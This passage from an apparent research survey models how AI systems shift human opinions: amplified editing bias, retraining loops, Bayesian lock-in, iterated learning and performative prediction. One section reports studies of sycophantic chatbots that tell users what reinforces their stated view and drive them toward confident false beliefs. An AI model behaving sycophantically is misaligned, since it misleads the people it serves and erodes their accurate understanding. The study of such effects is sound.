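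For a given set of original opinions, the rule has exactly one fixed point. Suppose two populations have the same original opinions but different current ones. If we apply the rule to both and subtract one result from the other, the first and third terms cancel because they are identical in both populations. This leaves an average of the differences in current opinions, multiplied by m·(1 − s). The largest difference therefore shrinks to at most 63% of its size at every step, and to less than 1% of its starting size after ten steps. Two different fixed points would not move closer together, so there can be only one, and every population with these original opinions moves towards it.

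### How much the network amplifies the bias

Suppose that everyone has the same stubbornness and receives as much attention in total as they give. The population's average X then follows a single equation, and it settles at

X = [s·X₀ + (1 − s)(1 − m)·ν] / [s + (1 − s)(1 − m)]

where X₀ is the average original opinion. This is a weighted average of where people started and where the AI stands. It has the same form as the result in the DeepMind model when developers train assistants on fixed principles, with people's attachment to their original views in place of their contact with the world.

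Editing everyone's original opinions once would move the average by (1 − m)·(ν − X₀), which Tsirtsis and colleagues call the one-off bias. Dividing the long-run shift, X − X₀, by the one-off bias gives the amplification factor

(1 − s) / [s + (1 − s)(1 − m)]

For s = 0.3 and m = 0.9, this is 0.7/0.37, or about 1.9. If the original average is 0.4 and ν is 0.8, the one-off bias is 0.04 and the population ends at 0.476. The bias is amplified because the editing repeats. Readers first adopt 70% of the 0.04, which is 0.028. Their next posts start from a slightly higher position, the AI edits those too, and each round adds 63% of what the previous round added. The sum of all rounds is 0.076.

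| Stubbornness s | m = 0.5 (heavy editing) | m = 0.9 | m = 0.99 (light editing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

The factor exceeds 1 when m·(1 − s) > s. For m = 0.9, stubbornness s must be below about 0.47. When s is above 0.5, the network always dampens the bias. The lightest editing has the largest factors only because its one-off bias is so small, and heavier editing always moves the population further in total.

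Editing can move some groups much more than others. If two camps listen only to their own members and have averages of 0.2 and 0.8, neither average changes without editing. With s = 0.3, m = 0.9 and the AI's neutral point again at 0.8, the first camp's average moves to 0.31 and the second's stays at 0.8, so the camps end up closer together only because the first one moved.

### Simulations on a Twitter network

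Real editing is not linear, and real users have unequal influence. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore fitted a curve for each topic to Gemma 3 12B's edits and simulated the rule on a network of 81,306 Twitter users with about 1.8 million follower ties. A fixed share of users had the AI edit everything they posted. Original opinions clustered around 0.25 and 0.75. Each simulation lasted 100 steps and ran 20 times with different random draws.

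The simulated population started out slightly against abortion, and its average opinion became more favourable as more users adopted the AI. Across topics, a larger AI bias moved the average further in the direction of that bias. With 60% of users adopting the AI, the long-run shift on abortion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias.

The 8.9 is the largest value from a range of settings, and it depends on the values assumed for users' average stubbornness and the share who originally leaned in favour. The shift was larger when users were less stubborn, and it was greatest when opinions were almost balanced and the AI favoured the smaller side. In the formula for straight-line editing, a factor of 8.9 requires a stubbornness of about 0.1 or less. Nobody has measured how stubborn the users of these platforms are on abortion, so the simulations support the claim that a small bias can grow, but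 not any particular estimate of how much.

The proof of a single fixed point also does not apply to the fitted curves. On the Twitter network, some users' opinions kept changing indefinitely, although the average settled. When users were stubborn enough, everyone's opinion settled.

The rule also assumes that editing changes only what readers perceive, but co-writing experiments suggest editing can shift the writer's views too. Under the rule, the AI edits every post by an adopter, and adopters never reject a version that misrepresents them. Tsirtsis and colleagues had no human participants and call for a large study on a real platform.

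They also audited X's explanation button with 78 posts about abortion and found that Grok's comments backed pro-life posts an estimated 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones. Most of the gap came from one line in X's published instructions that encourages challenges to mainstream narratives. Without that line, the gap was not statistically significant.

### An AI that retrains on the opinions it has moved

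In these equations the AI is fixed, so m and ν stay the same however far opinions move. *Opinion Dynamics in Learning Systems* (Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, 2026), an earlier extension of Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, includes retraining. It models a platform that predicts each person's opinion and recommends content to match. In each round, people first move a share *a* of the way from their original opinion to the platform's prediction. They then discuss the topic with their contacts under Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, with this mixed position as their anchor. Finally, the platform retrains on the resulting opinions, which become its next predictions.

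Two people with original opinions of 0.2 and 0.8 listen only to each other, and each has a stubbornness of 0.5. Without a platform, they settle at 0.4 and 0.6. If a = 0.5 and the platform predicts 0.4 and 0.6, the next discussion starts from 0.3 and 0.7 and ends at 0.43 and 0.57. Further rounds bring them to 0.44 and 0.56. With a = 0.9, they settle at 0.486 and 0.514.

The platform in this example has no bias and makes no errors about the past. It brings people's opinions closer together because its predictions carry the effect of one discussion into the next, which gradually weakens the hold of the original opinions. The average stays at 0.5. Wu and colleagues prove that, if everyone is equally open to influence and has the same number of contacts, the average never changes, while disagreement shrinks as a grows. As a approaches 1, everyone ends up with the same opinion, even though the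 plain rule predicts lasting disagreement. If the network is connected and at least one person is somewhat stubborn, opinions settle at a single fixed point, but more slowly the more people follow the platform.

Retraining also creates links between people who never meet. *How predictions drive consensus* (2026), an article by two of the authors for the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, gives the example of a shopper who looks at five products and then buys a laptop. A stranger who later views the same five products is recommended that laptop. In the equations, the platform may observe only some people and predict their average for everyone else. A person who ignores all their contacts but gives some weight to the platform is then influenced by people they have no tie to.

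Wu and colleagues also let the platform push one person towards a chosen opinion while it predicts everyone else accurately. In a fully connected network, this shifts the opinion of even a person who ignores the platform entirely, and the effect grows with the weight that the others give to the platform's predictions. An estimate of this effect that leaves out retraining would therefore be too low. In a simulation on part of the social network Pokec, where the platform steered 10% of users, the opinion of one user who ignored it shifted further with each retraining.

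Wu and colleagues' other simulations used 1,789 Yelp users and took star ratings of one restaurant as the original opinions, so they concern taste rather than moral values. When people started each round entirely from the platform's prediction (a = 1), disagreement fell almost to zero with all four prediction methods tested. In most of the remaining runs, they drew a from values around 0.9, which they assumed rather than measured.

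Whether platforms make people agree also depends on where in the process the platform acts. *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (Chitra and Musco, 2019) uses the same anchored rule but lets the platform change how much users see of one another, to show them content they agree with. Changing 40% of the total strength of ties in networks from Reddit and Twitter raised polarization, the spread of opinions around the average, more than 40-fold.

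Neither Wu and colleagues nor Tsirtsis and colleagues model an editing AI that is retrained, but it is easy to combine their equations. Suppose that the neutral point ν follows the population's average at the retraining rate r. At a fixed point the two must be equal, so editing no longer moves the average, and people's attachment to their original opinions brings it back to X₀. The lasting shift becomes a temporary one. Now suppose that after each retraining the developer tunes the model so that ν is always a distance δ above the current average. The population then settles at

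X₀ + (1 − s)(1 − m)·δ/s

With δ = 0.4, s = 0.3 and m = 0.9, the shift is 0.093, compared with 0.076 for the fixed AI. If people had no stubbornness, the average would show runaway drift, rising by 0.04 at every step until it reached the end of the scale.

Which case is closer to reality depends on where a model's bias comes from. Models from different families had largely similar biases, which Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest may be due to overlapping internet training data. Such a bias could fade as the data changed. But the bias in Grok's explanations came mostly from an instruction, which stays in place through retraining until X removes it.

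## Bayesian models of people who trust an AI trained on their own beliefs

The models described so far track a person's position but not how sure the person is of it. In a Bayesian model, people have a belief and an amount of evidence for it, and the more evidence they think they have, the less a new observation changes their belief. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model to argue that a whole population can become certain of a wrong answer even while everyone keeps observing the world. The model covers factual beliefs, such as the average yield of a new wheat variety, not values.

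### The same observations, counted again

The model has N − 1 people and one AI. In every round, each person makes one noisy observation of the unknown quantity. A person's private estimate is the average of their own observations. The AI pools everyone's current beliefs, and people then add its answer to their own observations as if it were independent evidence.

Let E(t) be the amount of evidence a person thinks they have after round t, measured in observations. The AI gives each person a trust of T1, and each person gives the AI a trust of T2. A trust of 0.1 means that a belief said to rest on 50 observations counts as five. If one round covers the full trip from people to the AI and back (two steps in the paper's equations), then

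E(t) = t + G·E(t − 1), where G = (N − 1)·T1·T2

The first term is the person's own observations. The second contains everything people believed in the previous round, including what they had already taken from the AI. The first pass through the AI is useful because it gives people information from others' observations. On later passes, the same observations come back and people count them again.

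If G is 0.5, E grows to about 2t, so perceived evidence grows roughly in proportion to real evidence. If G is 2, E is 1, 4, 11 and 26 in the first four rounds and 2,036 in the tenth, by which time a hundred people would have made 1,000 observations between them. A person's tenth observation, which would have a weight of one in ten if they worked alone, has a weight of one in 2,036.

Early observations gain weight at the expense of later ones. At G = 2, observations from the first round have a weight of 1,023 by round ten, about half of the total, and those from the second round have a weight of 511. Each round's observations have about half the weight of the previous round's, however long the process runs, so the estimate never contains more than a few rounds' worth of information. Qiu and colleagues prove that the threshold is G = 1. Below it, old observations all end up with the same weight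 and the estimate converges on the truth. Above it, the probability that beliefs reach the exact truth is zero.

The appendix of the 2025 paper states this result for the private estimate. This must be an error, because the private estimate averages ever more independent observations and so converges to the truth. The proof is about the estimate that combines private observations with the AI's answer, and the theorem holds for that estimate.

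People can end up close to the truth even though their probability of being exactly right is zero. At G = 2, the frozen estimate is as accurate as the average of three rounds of everybody's observations, which is 300 observations for 100 people. If a single observation is typically off by 1, the frozen estimate is typically off by 0.06. The error is larger when early observations share a bias or when the world changes later. For example, if the true value is 0 for ten rounds and then jumps to 1, people's beliefs at G = 2 never rise above about 0.001. This is lock-in in the strict sense, which the basic DeepMind model produced only when the assistant stopped learning.

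It lasts only while people keep trusting the AI. Ninety rounds after the jump, the private estimates have reached 0.9, and in the equations a person who ignored the AI for one round would return to that estimate at once. If trust fell until G was 0.5, the inflated part of the evidence would halve every round. Qiu and colleagues extend the theorem to trust that changes slowly, provided that the sum of T1·T2 over all people stays above some number greater than 1. The quick return depends on people keeping a separate tally of what they saw for themselves, which is hard after months of consulting an assistant.

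### Adding evidence or averaging it

With 100 people and both trusts at 0.1, G is 1. With a million people, trusts of 0.001 are enough for G to reach 1. The theorem would therefore predict lock-in for any widely used assistant that people trust even slightly.

That conclusion comes from the assumption that the AI adds up everyone's evidence. If it reported the average amount of evidence per person instead, G would be T1·T2, whatever the value of N. Lock-in would then require T1·T2 to be above 1, so at least one side would have to treat the other as having more evidence than it reports. If both trusts were 1 or less, beliefs would always reach the truth.

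Adding is correct in the first round, when 100 people hold 100 separate observations, and averaging throws that information away. But a chatbot answers in words, without a count of the observations behind its answer. The weight users give it probably depends more on its reputation and tone than on how many people contributed to its training data. If so, the role of N is the least secure part of the theorem. Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100 language-model agents and analysed chat logs, but they looked for lost diversity and did not estimate T1 or T2 for real users.

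Averaging does not guarantee a good outcome either. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from DeGroot's averaging rule. Each person receives a single noisy observation, and an AI trains on a weighted average of people's beliefs. Everyone ends up agreeing, but the AI changes how much each person's observation counts towards the consensus. If people listen to one another equally, the model reduces to the rent example. Suppose the observations average 0.5, but the training data over-represent one group, so the AI starts at 0.4. With a = r = 0.1, everybody settles at 0.45. The error is permanent, even though nobody has become overconfident, because no new observations arrive to correct it.

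### If people know where the answer comes from

The people in Qiu and colleagues' model mistakenly treat the AI's partly recycled answers as entirely new. If everyone knew the update rule, the trust levels and the AI's earlier answers, they could subtract the old part of each new answer. That would leave the latest observations of the whole population, and people would learn much faster than they could alone.

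Real users don't have those figures. They may know that an assistant learned from people like them, but not how much of a particular answer repeats what an earlier version told those people. They could still trust all of its answers less. People who ignore the AI drop out of the sum in the formula, so at G = 2 lock-in ends once half of the users ignore it.

People can count the same evidence more than once even if the AI is never retrained. Suppose a platform's AI labels a post as doubtful, and the label is good enough to justify halving the odds that the post is true. Five users then repeat the label's verdict. A sixth user who treats the label and the five verdicts as separate evidence divides the odds by 64 instead of 2. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) models such sequences by adding up private impressions, AI labels and earlier users' judgements as evidence. It also allows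 for the finding that people often update less than Bayes' rule prescribes, which would weaken the effect.

### Chains of learners

An older Bayesian result predicts a different endpoint. In iterated learning, each person learns from the previous person's examples, then produces examples for the next. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007 that the first person's view eventually has no influence, and beliefs in such a chain converge to the learners' prior, meaning what they considered likely before they saw any examples.

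Suppose a new verb could have a regular or an irregular past tense. Each learner starts out 80% sure that it is regular and hears one example, which has a 90% chance of matching the teacher's form. The learner then picks a form at random, with each form's chance equal to the probability the learner now gives it, and teaches the next learner. If the first teacher uses the irregular form, the chance that a learner adopts it is 63% in the first generation, 43% in the second, 23% in the fifth and 20% from about the tenth, which is the probability learners gave it before hearing any examples. More examples per generation would slow this decline but not change the final 20%.

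People behave roughly this way in at least one laboratory task. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports an experiment by Kalish and colleagues in which each participant learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous participant's answers. Within one to four generations, the answers formed a straight rising line, whatever the starting relationship.

A chain of learners loses evidence because each learner starts with the same prior, which pulls the estimate slightly toward it every time, while the original evidence enters only once. Qiu and colleagues' model loses evidence for the opposite reason, because early observations gain weight with every round. A chain can preserve the original information if later learners get enough data. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) proves that, for learners who estimate a linear relationship, a suitable schedule of sample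 sizes keeps the expected estimate close to the starting point with high probability.

If people and an AI take turns in the chain, the result depends on the priors of both. Suppose the AI's prior for the irregular form is 60% and people's is still 20%. With a single example each time, as before, 32% of people and 42% of AI versions end up with the irregular form. People's use of it permanently rises by 12 points, even though neither side observed anything beyond these examples or trusted the other too much.

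The result depends on learners picking hypotheses at random in proportion to their probability. A learner who always picked the likelier version would copy whichever form they heard, and the chain would end at 50% irregular instead of 20%. If the prior for the regular form were 95%, the same learner would never adopt the irregular one. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) raises this issue for language models, which may choose randomly or deterministically. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) cautions that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. However, *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* cites work by Ferdinand and colleagues in which learners that did not follow Bayes' rule showed the same dynamics, because they too learned and reproduced imperfectly.

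### An ideal reasoner and an agreeable chatbot

The feedback loop can also occur within a single conversation. Some chatbot users have reportedly become convinced of outlandish ideas, and one project has documented almost 300 such reports. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this happens only to people who think carelessly. They modelled a user who makes none of the usual errors of reasoning.

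The user wants to know which of two statements is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts out 50% confident in each. In each round she voices one of the two opinions, with probability equal to her current confidence in it. The chatbot looks at two facts, each of which points to the truth with probability 60%. With probability π it replies sycophantically, making whatever claim, true or false, would most strengthen the opinion she just voiced. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random. She then updates by Bayes' rule. Each reply changes her odds by a factor of 1.5, so she reaches 99% confidence in the false statement once she has received 12 more replies for it than against it.

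Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each value of π and counted how many users reached that point. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot. The share rose with π, was significantly above the impartial baseline even at π = 0.1, and reached half when the chatbot was always sycophantic. A chatbot that made things up at random, without regard to the user's opinion, also misled users, but less often.

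Limiting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but did not remove it. If vaccines are safe, at least one of the two facts suggests otherwise 64% of the time, so a fully sycophantic but truthful chatbot can give a user who voices the false opinion a supporting fact in 64% of rounds, compared with 40% for an impartial one. Once her belief in the false statement is above about 71%, the average reply strengthens it. For any π below about 0.42 there is no such threshold, and she would return to the truth in a long enough conversation, although she might have acted on the false belief by then.

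Warning users also helped only in part. Chandra and colleagues modelled a user who knows exactly how such a chatbot works and estimates π along with the answer. Far fewer of these users spiralled. When the chatbot could invent claims, their risk was still significantly above the baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5, but it fell beyond 0.6 because constant agreement is easy to notice. The truthful chatbot misled informed users more often than the inventing one did, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect. People who know that an AI learned from them, but have to infer from its answers how much it learned, would face the same difficulty.

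The values of π, the two facts and the 60% are illustrative, though the paper cites a measurement of 50–70% sycophancy in leading models. Real users may also differ from an ideal reasoner, and people who update less than Bayes' rule prescribes would need more replies to spiral.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, derive that users' average belief does not change when a chatbot always draws its examples from the user's own hypothesis. Suppose a user is 30% sure of hypothesis A, so she states A 30% of the time and B otherwise, and the chatbot's example has a 90% chance of fitting the hypothesis she stated. Her belief in A then becomes either 79% or 5%, but the average over many such users is still 30%. After many rounds, about 30% of them are certain of A and 70% are certain of B, whichever is true. The arithmetic is the same as in iterated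 learning, where a chain of new learners returns to the prior. Here one person accumulates all the examples, so her confidence grows.

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction with 557 people, who tried to guess a rule for sets of three numbers. They saw 2-4-6, stated a guess, and received another set from a chatbot in each of two further rounds. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Of the people given sets unrelated to their guesses, 29.5% found it, compared with 5.9% of those who used GPT-5.1 without special instructions and 8.4% of those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. The unmodified chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as the openly sycophantic versions did. When the sets were chosen to contradict the guess, 14.1% found the rule, which was not significantly more than with confirming sets, so the evidence that confirmation itself does harm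 is weaker than the gap between 29.5% and 5.9% suggests. The unrelated-sets group also had the highest dropout rate before the final rating (16.1%, against 1.8% in the confirming group), which may have raised its success rate somewhat.

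## When repeated retraining on AI-influenced human data settles down

Developers retrain a model when its predictions stop fitting new data, which the model itself has influenced. Retraining can still converge if people's response to the model is weak enough. Performative prediction is the theory of when this happens. Most of it concerns predictions of behaviour, such as loan defaults, clicks or the next word of a text. It applies to values only if an expressed opinion can count as the outcome a model predicts.

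### Stable and optimal models

In one of the theory's first examples, a bank charges a high interest rate to an applicant it expects to default, and the high rate makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) describes such situations with a distribution map, a rule that gives the data people would produce in response to each model a developer could deploy. A model is performatively stable if it fits the data it brings about better than any other model would. Retraining then returns the same model, so the model is a fixed point of retraining. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data it would itself bring about.

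Their example is a biased coin, but the same arithmetic applies to a streaming service. Suppose half of the viewers lean towards political documentaries and have a 60% chance of watching a given one, while the other half have a 40% chance. The service displays the film more prominently to people it expects to watch. This moves each group's chance further from 50% than it was originally, by 30% of the gap between the prediction and 50%. A model trained before the service does this predicts 60% for the first half. Deploying it raises their viewing to 63%, so the next model predicts 63%, the one after that predicts 63.9%, and the sequence settles at 64.3%. The model is then stable because its predictions match viewers' behaviour.

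The optimal model predicts that these viewers will watch 75% of the time, but they then watch only 67.5% of the time. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's (0.225 against 0.230), because viewers' behaviour is easier to predict when the chance that they watch is further from 50%. A developer who looked for the optimal model would therefore push viewers further from where they started than one who kept retraining.

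### Why a weak response leads to convergence

If two models differ by D, the data they bring about differ by at most k·D, where k is the feedback strength, which Perdomo and colleagues call the sensitivity ε. The distance between two sets of data is the smallest average distance the points of one must move to produce the other. The theorem also needs two properties of the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Its slope must not change by more than β when the model or the data change by one unit, and it must curve upwards by at least γ everywhere, like a bowl without a flat stretch. If k is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

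The proof follows two models through one round of retraining. Since they differ by D, their data differ by at most k·D. The loss on the first set of data has zero slope at its lowest point. The loss on the second set has a slope of at most β·k·D at that point. Because this slope changes by at least γ per unit of distance, the lowest point of the second loss is at most β·k·D/γ away. Each round thus multiplies the distance between any two models by at most k·β/γ. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining leads to the same model from any starting point. With squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is k < 1. In the streaming example, k is 0.3.

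Perdomo and colleagues also prove that none of the three conditions can be dropped, by constructing cases in which retraining never settles. Suppose that all drivers avoid a road if its predicted share of traffic is one half or more, and all take it otherwise. If a model predicts 0, the actual share is 1. The retrained model then predicts 1, the actual share falls to 0, and the predictions keep alternating. No model is stable, because a tiny change in the prediction around one half reverses every driver's behaviour.

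If the loss also changes at a limited rate as the data change, every stable model is close to every optimal one when k is small. A developer can't observe this closeness directly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that retraining reaches the stable point only after infinitely many rounds, so in practice developers stop once the updates become small. But the model can still be far from the stable point when updates are small. If each round shrinks the remaining distance by only 5%, the model is still 19 times as far from the stable point as its last update moved it.

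### The part of the data that the model does not influence

The theorem provides little information about strong feedback, and many platforms have considerable influence over what people see. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) assumes that the data always contain a stable signal, such as the quality of a video.

Let S be the stable signal and y the model's output, for instance its position on whether adult children should pay rent, with 0 as neutral and positive numbers in favour. The average position people express after the developer deploys the model is

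m(t) = g·S + k·y(t)

where g is the strength of the signal. The developer then chooses the next output y to minimise (y − m)² + d·y². The second term is a penalty on large outputs, a common training technique known as regularisation, and d is its weight (not the listening threshold of the bounded confidence models). The minimum is where the slope 2(y − m) + 2d·y is zero, which gives y = m/(1 + d), and so

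y(t+1) = [g·S + k·y(t)] / (1 + d)

As with the one-line rules in the first section, stability depends on the multiplier on the old value, here k/(1 + d). The fixed point is g·S/(1 + d − k). Unless the model starts exactly there, it converges if and only if the absolute value of k is below 1 + d. The condition uses the absolute value because k can be negative, as when drivers avoid a road that the model recommends. The outputs then jump from one side of the fixed point to the other, and still converge if the jumps shrink.

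The table follows a model that starts at 0, with g = 0.2 and S = 1.

| Feedback k | Penalty d | First three retrainings | After ten | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.20, 0.34, 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.20, 0.44, 0.73 | 5.19 | none |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.14, 0.27, 0.37 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

In the second row, runaway drift, people's expressed views overshoot the model's output, the next model adopts the overshoot, and the output grows without limit. This can't happen in the averaging models of the earlier sections, because people move towards the AI but never past it. A recommender can cause runaway drift if a slightly higher prediction makes an item much more prominent.

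In the third row, the penalty restores convergence. Such a penalty is usually used to keep a model from fitting noise, but Hardt shows that it can also control feedback of any strength. However, it introduces a systematic error. When the model's output is 1.00, people express an average of 1.40, so the model keeps underestimating them.

In the third row, the end point equals S only because g + k happens to equal 1 + d. With d = 2.4, twice the feedback strength (a choice Hardt mentions as safe), the model would settle at 0.09. The size of the result thus depends on a setting the developer picks. But if the model covers many topics with the same k, each ends at the same multiple of its stable signal, so the topics keep their order and signs. Hardt describes this stabilising behaviour as "directional, not absolute".

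When only the order matters, as in a ranking, developers can instead rescale the whole model to a fixed size after each retraining. Hardt proves that the model's direction then converges to the signal's for any positive k, unless the model starts out pointing exactly the opposite way. Each round, the tangent of half the angle between the two directions shrinks by at least a fraction k/(g + k). If the model's influence is nine times as strong as the signal, a model that starts at a right angle to the signal will be within 10 degrees of it after 24 retrainings, which take twelve years at two retrainings a year.

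### Reading k from two retrainings

In the recursion, each change in the model is k/(1 + d) times the previous change, so a developer who keeps three successive versions can calculate k. In the first row of the table, the outputs are 0, 0.20 and 0.34, so the changes are 0.20 and 0.14. Their ratio is 0.14/0.20 = 0.7, which equals k because d = 0. The signal contributes 0.34 − 0.7·0.20 = 0.20. The developer can then calculate the stable point, 0.20/(1 − 0.7) = 0.67, without further retraining.

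The method recovers only the product g·S, so it cannot distinguish a strong signal with little weight from a weak signal with a lot of weight.

The method also fails if conditions change between the two retrainings. Suppose k is 0.7 as before, but rents rise and the signal's contribution grows from 0.20 to 0.26 after the first retraining. The third output is then 0.40 instead of 0.34, both changes are 0.20, and the developer concludes that k is 1, which would mean no stable point exists. If the contribution had instead fallen to 0.06, the second change would have been zero and the developer would have estimated k as zero. With only a single series of models, the developer cannot separate a response to the AI from a change that would have happened anyway. Real model generations also differ in size, architecture and training methods, which the recursion holds constant.

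Convergence is more robust to change. If k stays below 1 + d by at least a fixed margin, the first model's influence still fades at a constant rate or faster, however the signal moves. The model then follows a moving target instead of settling at a fixed point.

Jumping to the calculated stable point has its own danger when feedback is strong. At k = 1.2 and d = 0, the formula g·S/(1 − k) gives −1.00, the opposite of the stable signal. A model with this output would be perfectly accurate, since people would express 0.20 − 1.20 = −1.00. So when k is above 1, the jump reverses what people lean towards on their own, and their response then matches the model's output. Ordinary retraining with a sufficient penalty does not cause this reversal.

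### Uneven feedback

People probably do not follow an AI equally on every topic. If k differs between topics, each topic has its own fixed point, and the model's ordering of topics can differ from the ordering in people's independent views. Suppose the signal contributes 0.2 on rent and 0.3 on tipping, while k is 0.8 for rent and 0.4 for tipping. Without a penalty, the model settles at 1.0 on rent and 0.5 on tipping, although people's independent views lean further towards tipping. A penalty above 0.6 would put tipping first again, but a developer would have to know both values of k to see that it was needed.

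In one of Hardt's examples, clicks on a platform depend 90% on the display ranking and 10% on quality, and repeated retraining still settles on quality. This is true only if the ranking affects all items equally. If some kinds of item gain more from prominence than others, their advantage becomes a permanent part of the result.

A model's answers on one topic can also influence people's views on another. Hardt handles this by replacing k with a matrix that has one entry for each pair of topics. The model then converges from every starting point if the matrix's spectral radius, its largest long-run amplification factor, is below 1 + d. The same recursion holds for yes-or-no answers when they are measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a yes.

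### Mixtures of human and model text

A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. With unlimited data and perfect training, it reproduces the word frequencies of its training text. Hardt uses this to apply the recursion to models trained partly on human text and partly on the previous model's output. If people wrote a share h of the text and their word frequencies never change, each retraining multiplies the model's distance from human usage by 1 − h. This is the earlier recursion with g = h, k = 1 − h and no penalty. Because g and k add to 1, the end point is human usage rather than a multiple of it.

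With 10% human text, the gap falls to 35% of its original size after ten generations and to 10% after 22. The gap still shrinks toward zero if the human share falls slowly, from 1/2 in the first generation to 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If the share halves each time (50%, 25%, 12.5%), 29% of the original gap remains forever. The gap shrinks toward zero if and only if the sum of all human shares grows without limit.

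Developers rarely discard old data, which makes the process much slower. If the pool keeps everything and each round adds one part human text and nine parts model text, the gap shrinks roughly as t to the power of −0.1, where t is the number of rounds. Halving the gap then takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. When each round uses only the latest mixture, halving takes seven rounds. These results leave out sampling error, which matters a great deal in laboratory runs that retrain real models for many generations.

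They also assume that text written by people is a stable signal. People who read and use AI output write differently afterwards, so only part of their text is independent of the model. If half of the training text comes from people, and 40% of what they write echoes the model, the stable share is only 30%, and each round shrinks the gap between the model and human usage by 30%. The model still ends up at human usage, provided that people keep returning to a view of their own. If they don't, there is no stable signal, as in the rent example at the beginning. How much independent data people keep producing is a question for models of social learning.

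### Retraining without assumptions about people

All of these results assume limits on how people respond. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, remove these limits by requiring a mixture of models, rather than a single model, to be stable. In a mixture, a random draw from a set of models determines which prediction each person sees.

Farina and Perdomo's proof uses regret, which is the total loss of a sequence of models minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same data. An algorithm has no regret if its average regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. Several standard training methods have this property, including gradient descent, which adjusts the model a little after each observation. Farina and Perdomo prove that a uniform mixture of all the models such an algorithm has deployed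 is approximately stable, and that its distance from exact stability is at most the average regret. This holds whether people respond strongly, weakly or in sudden jumps. Their example of a jump comes from schools in Wisconsin, where students qualify for extra help if their predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, so outcomes change abruptly at that point.

In the road example, a developer who retrains on all past data rather than only the latest round gets the predictions 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, and so on, which approach one half. The oscillation dies out, but the prediction of one half is always wrong by one half, because the drivers either all come or all stay away.

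The result extends to people whose behaviour depends on every model they have encountered, as when opinions build up over years. It then guarantees that no single model would have fitted the whole sequence of data noticeably better. Farina and Perdomo conclude that common algorithms "prevent runaway feedback loops", meaning loops in which developers have to keep updating the model because it no longer fits. People's positions may still move to an extreme. If an AI pushes a whole population to the end of a bounded scale and then predicts that everyone is there, the prediction is accurate and the loop is stable.

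A mixture also differs from a single stable model. Farina and Perdomo cite work by Anagnostides and colleagues showing that, once feedback exceeds the classical threshold, finding a single stable model belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient method.

### Several developers at once

People use assistants and platforms from several companies, and all of these products affect the data each company collects. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, describe this with a "reflexivity matrix". Each entry is a measure of how far a change in one developer's model can move the best retrained model of another developer, or of the same one. Stability depends on the matrix's spectral radius, its largest long-run amplification factor. If it is below 1, simultaneous retraining converges to a unique set of models from any starting point.

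Suppose two companies each have a feedback strength of 0.5 on their own data, so either company's model would settle if it were alone. If each also affects the other with a strength of 0.4, the spectral radius of the matrix of these strengths is 0.9 and both models still settle. If the cross-effect is 0.6, the spectral radius is 1.1, and with linear responses the models drift away from equilibrium together. Neither company could predict this from its own feedback strength alone.

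The pattern of influence matters as well as its strength. If four companies form a ring and each affects only the next one, with a strength of 0.8, the spectral radius is 0.8, which guarantees convergence. An earlier condition by Narang and colleagues combines all the effects into one number, here 1.6, which is too high to do so. The system can stay stable even when one-way influence is very strong, though there may be a large temporary disturbance. If company A affects B with a strength of 5, B does not affect A, and each affects itself with a strength of 0.5, a deviation of 1 in A's model moves B's by 5 in the first round. B's model is still off by 5 after the second round, and only then starts to return.

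Above the threshold, Mahrous and Di Pietro construct systems in which every developer who sees only its own data accumulates losses in proportion to time, whatever retraining method it uses. This negative result applies only to specially built systems with a chosen level of noise, and only for a limited period, which gets shorter the further the system is above the threshold. With the constants in their proof, the period is 50 rounds at a spectral radius of 1.01 and five at 1.1. They state that some systems above the threshold may well be learnable. A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model lowers the entries of the matrix, much as d does in Hardt's recursion, but it usually changes the equilibrium too.

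Nobody has measured such a matrix. The entries are hard to estimate because each one describes how one company's data would have changed if another company had deployed a different model. Events that affect all companies at once make this even harder.

### Settling is not the same as being right

A loop can converge to something other than what people would have valued without the AI. In the streaming example, k is small and every condition of the theorem holds, yet viewers who would have watched 60% of the time end up watching 64.3%. In the rent example with k = 0.7, the loop converges to 0.67. If people without the model would have expressed S (1), the loop has weakened their view by a third. If they would have expressed only the signal's contribution to the mixed data (0.20), the loop has more than tripled it. The recursion is the same in both cases, so no amount of retraining data could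 distinguish them.

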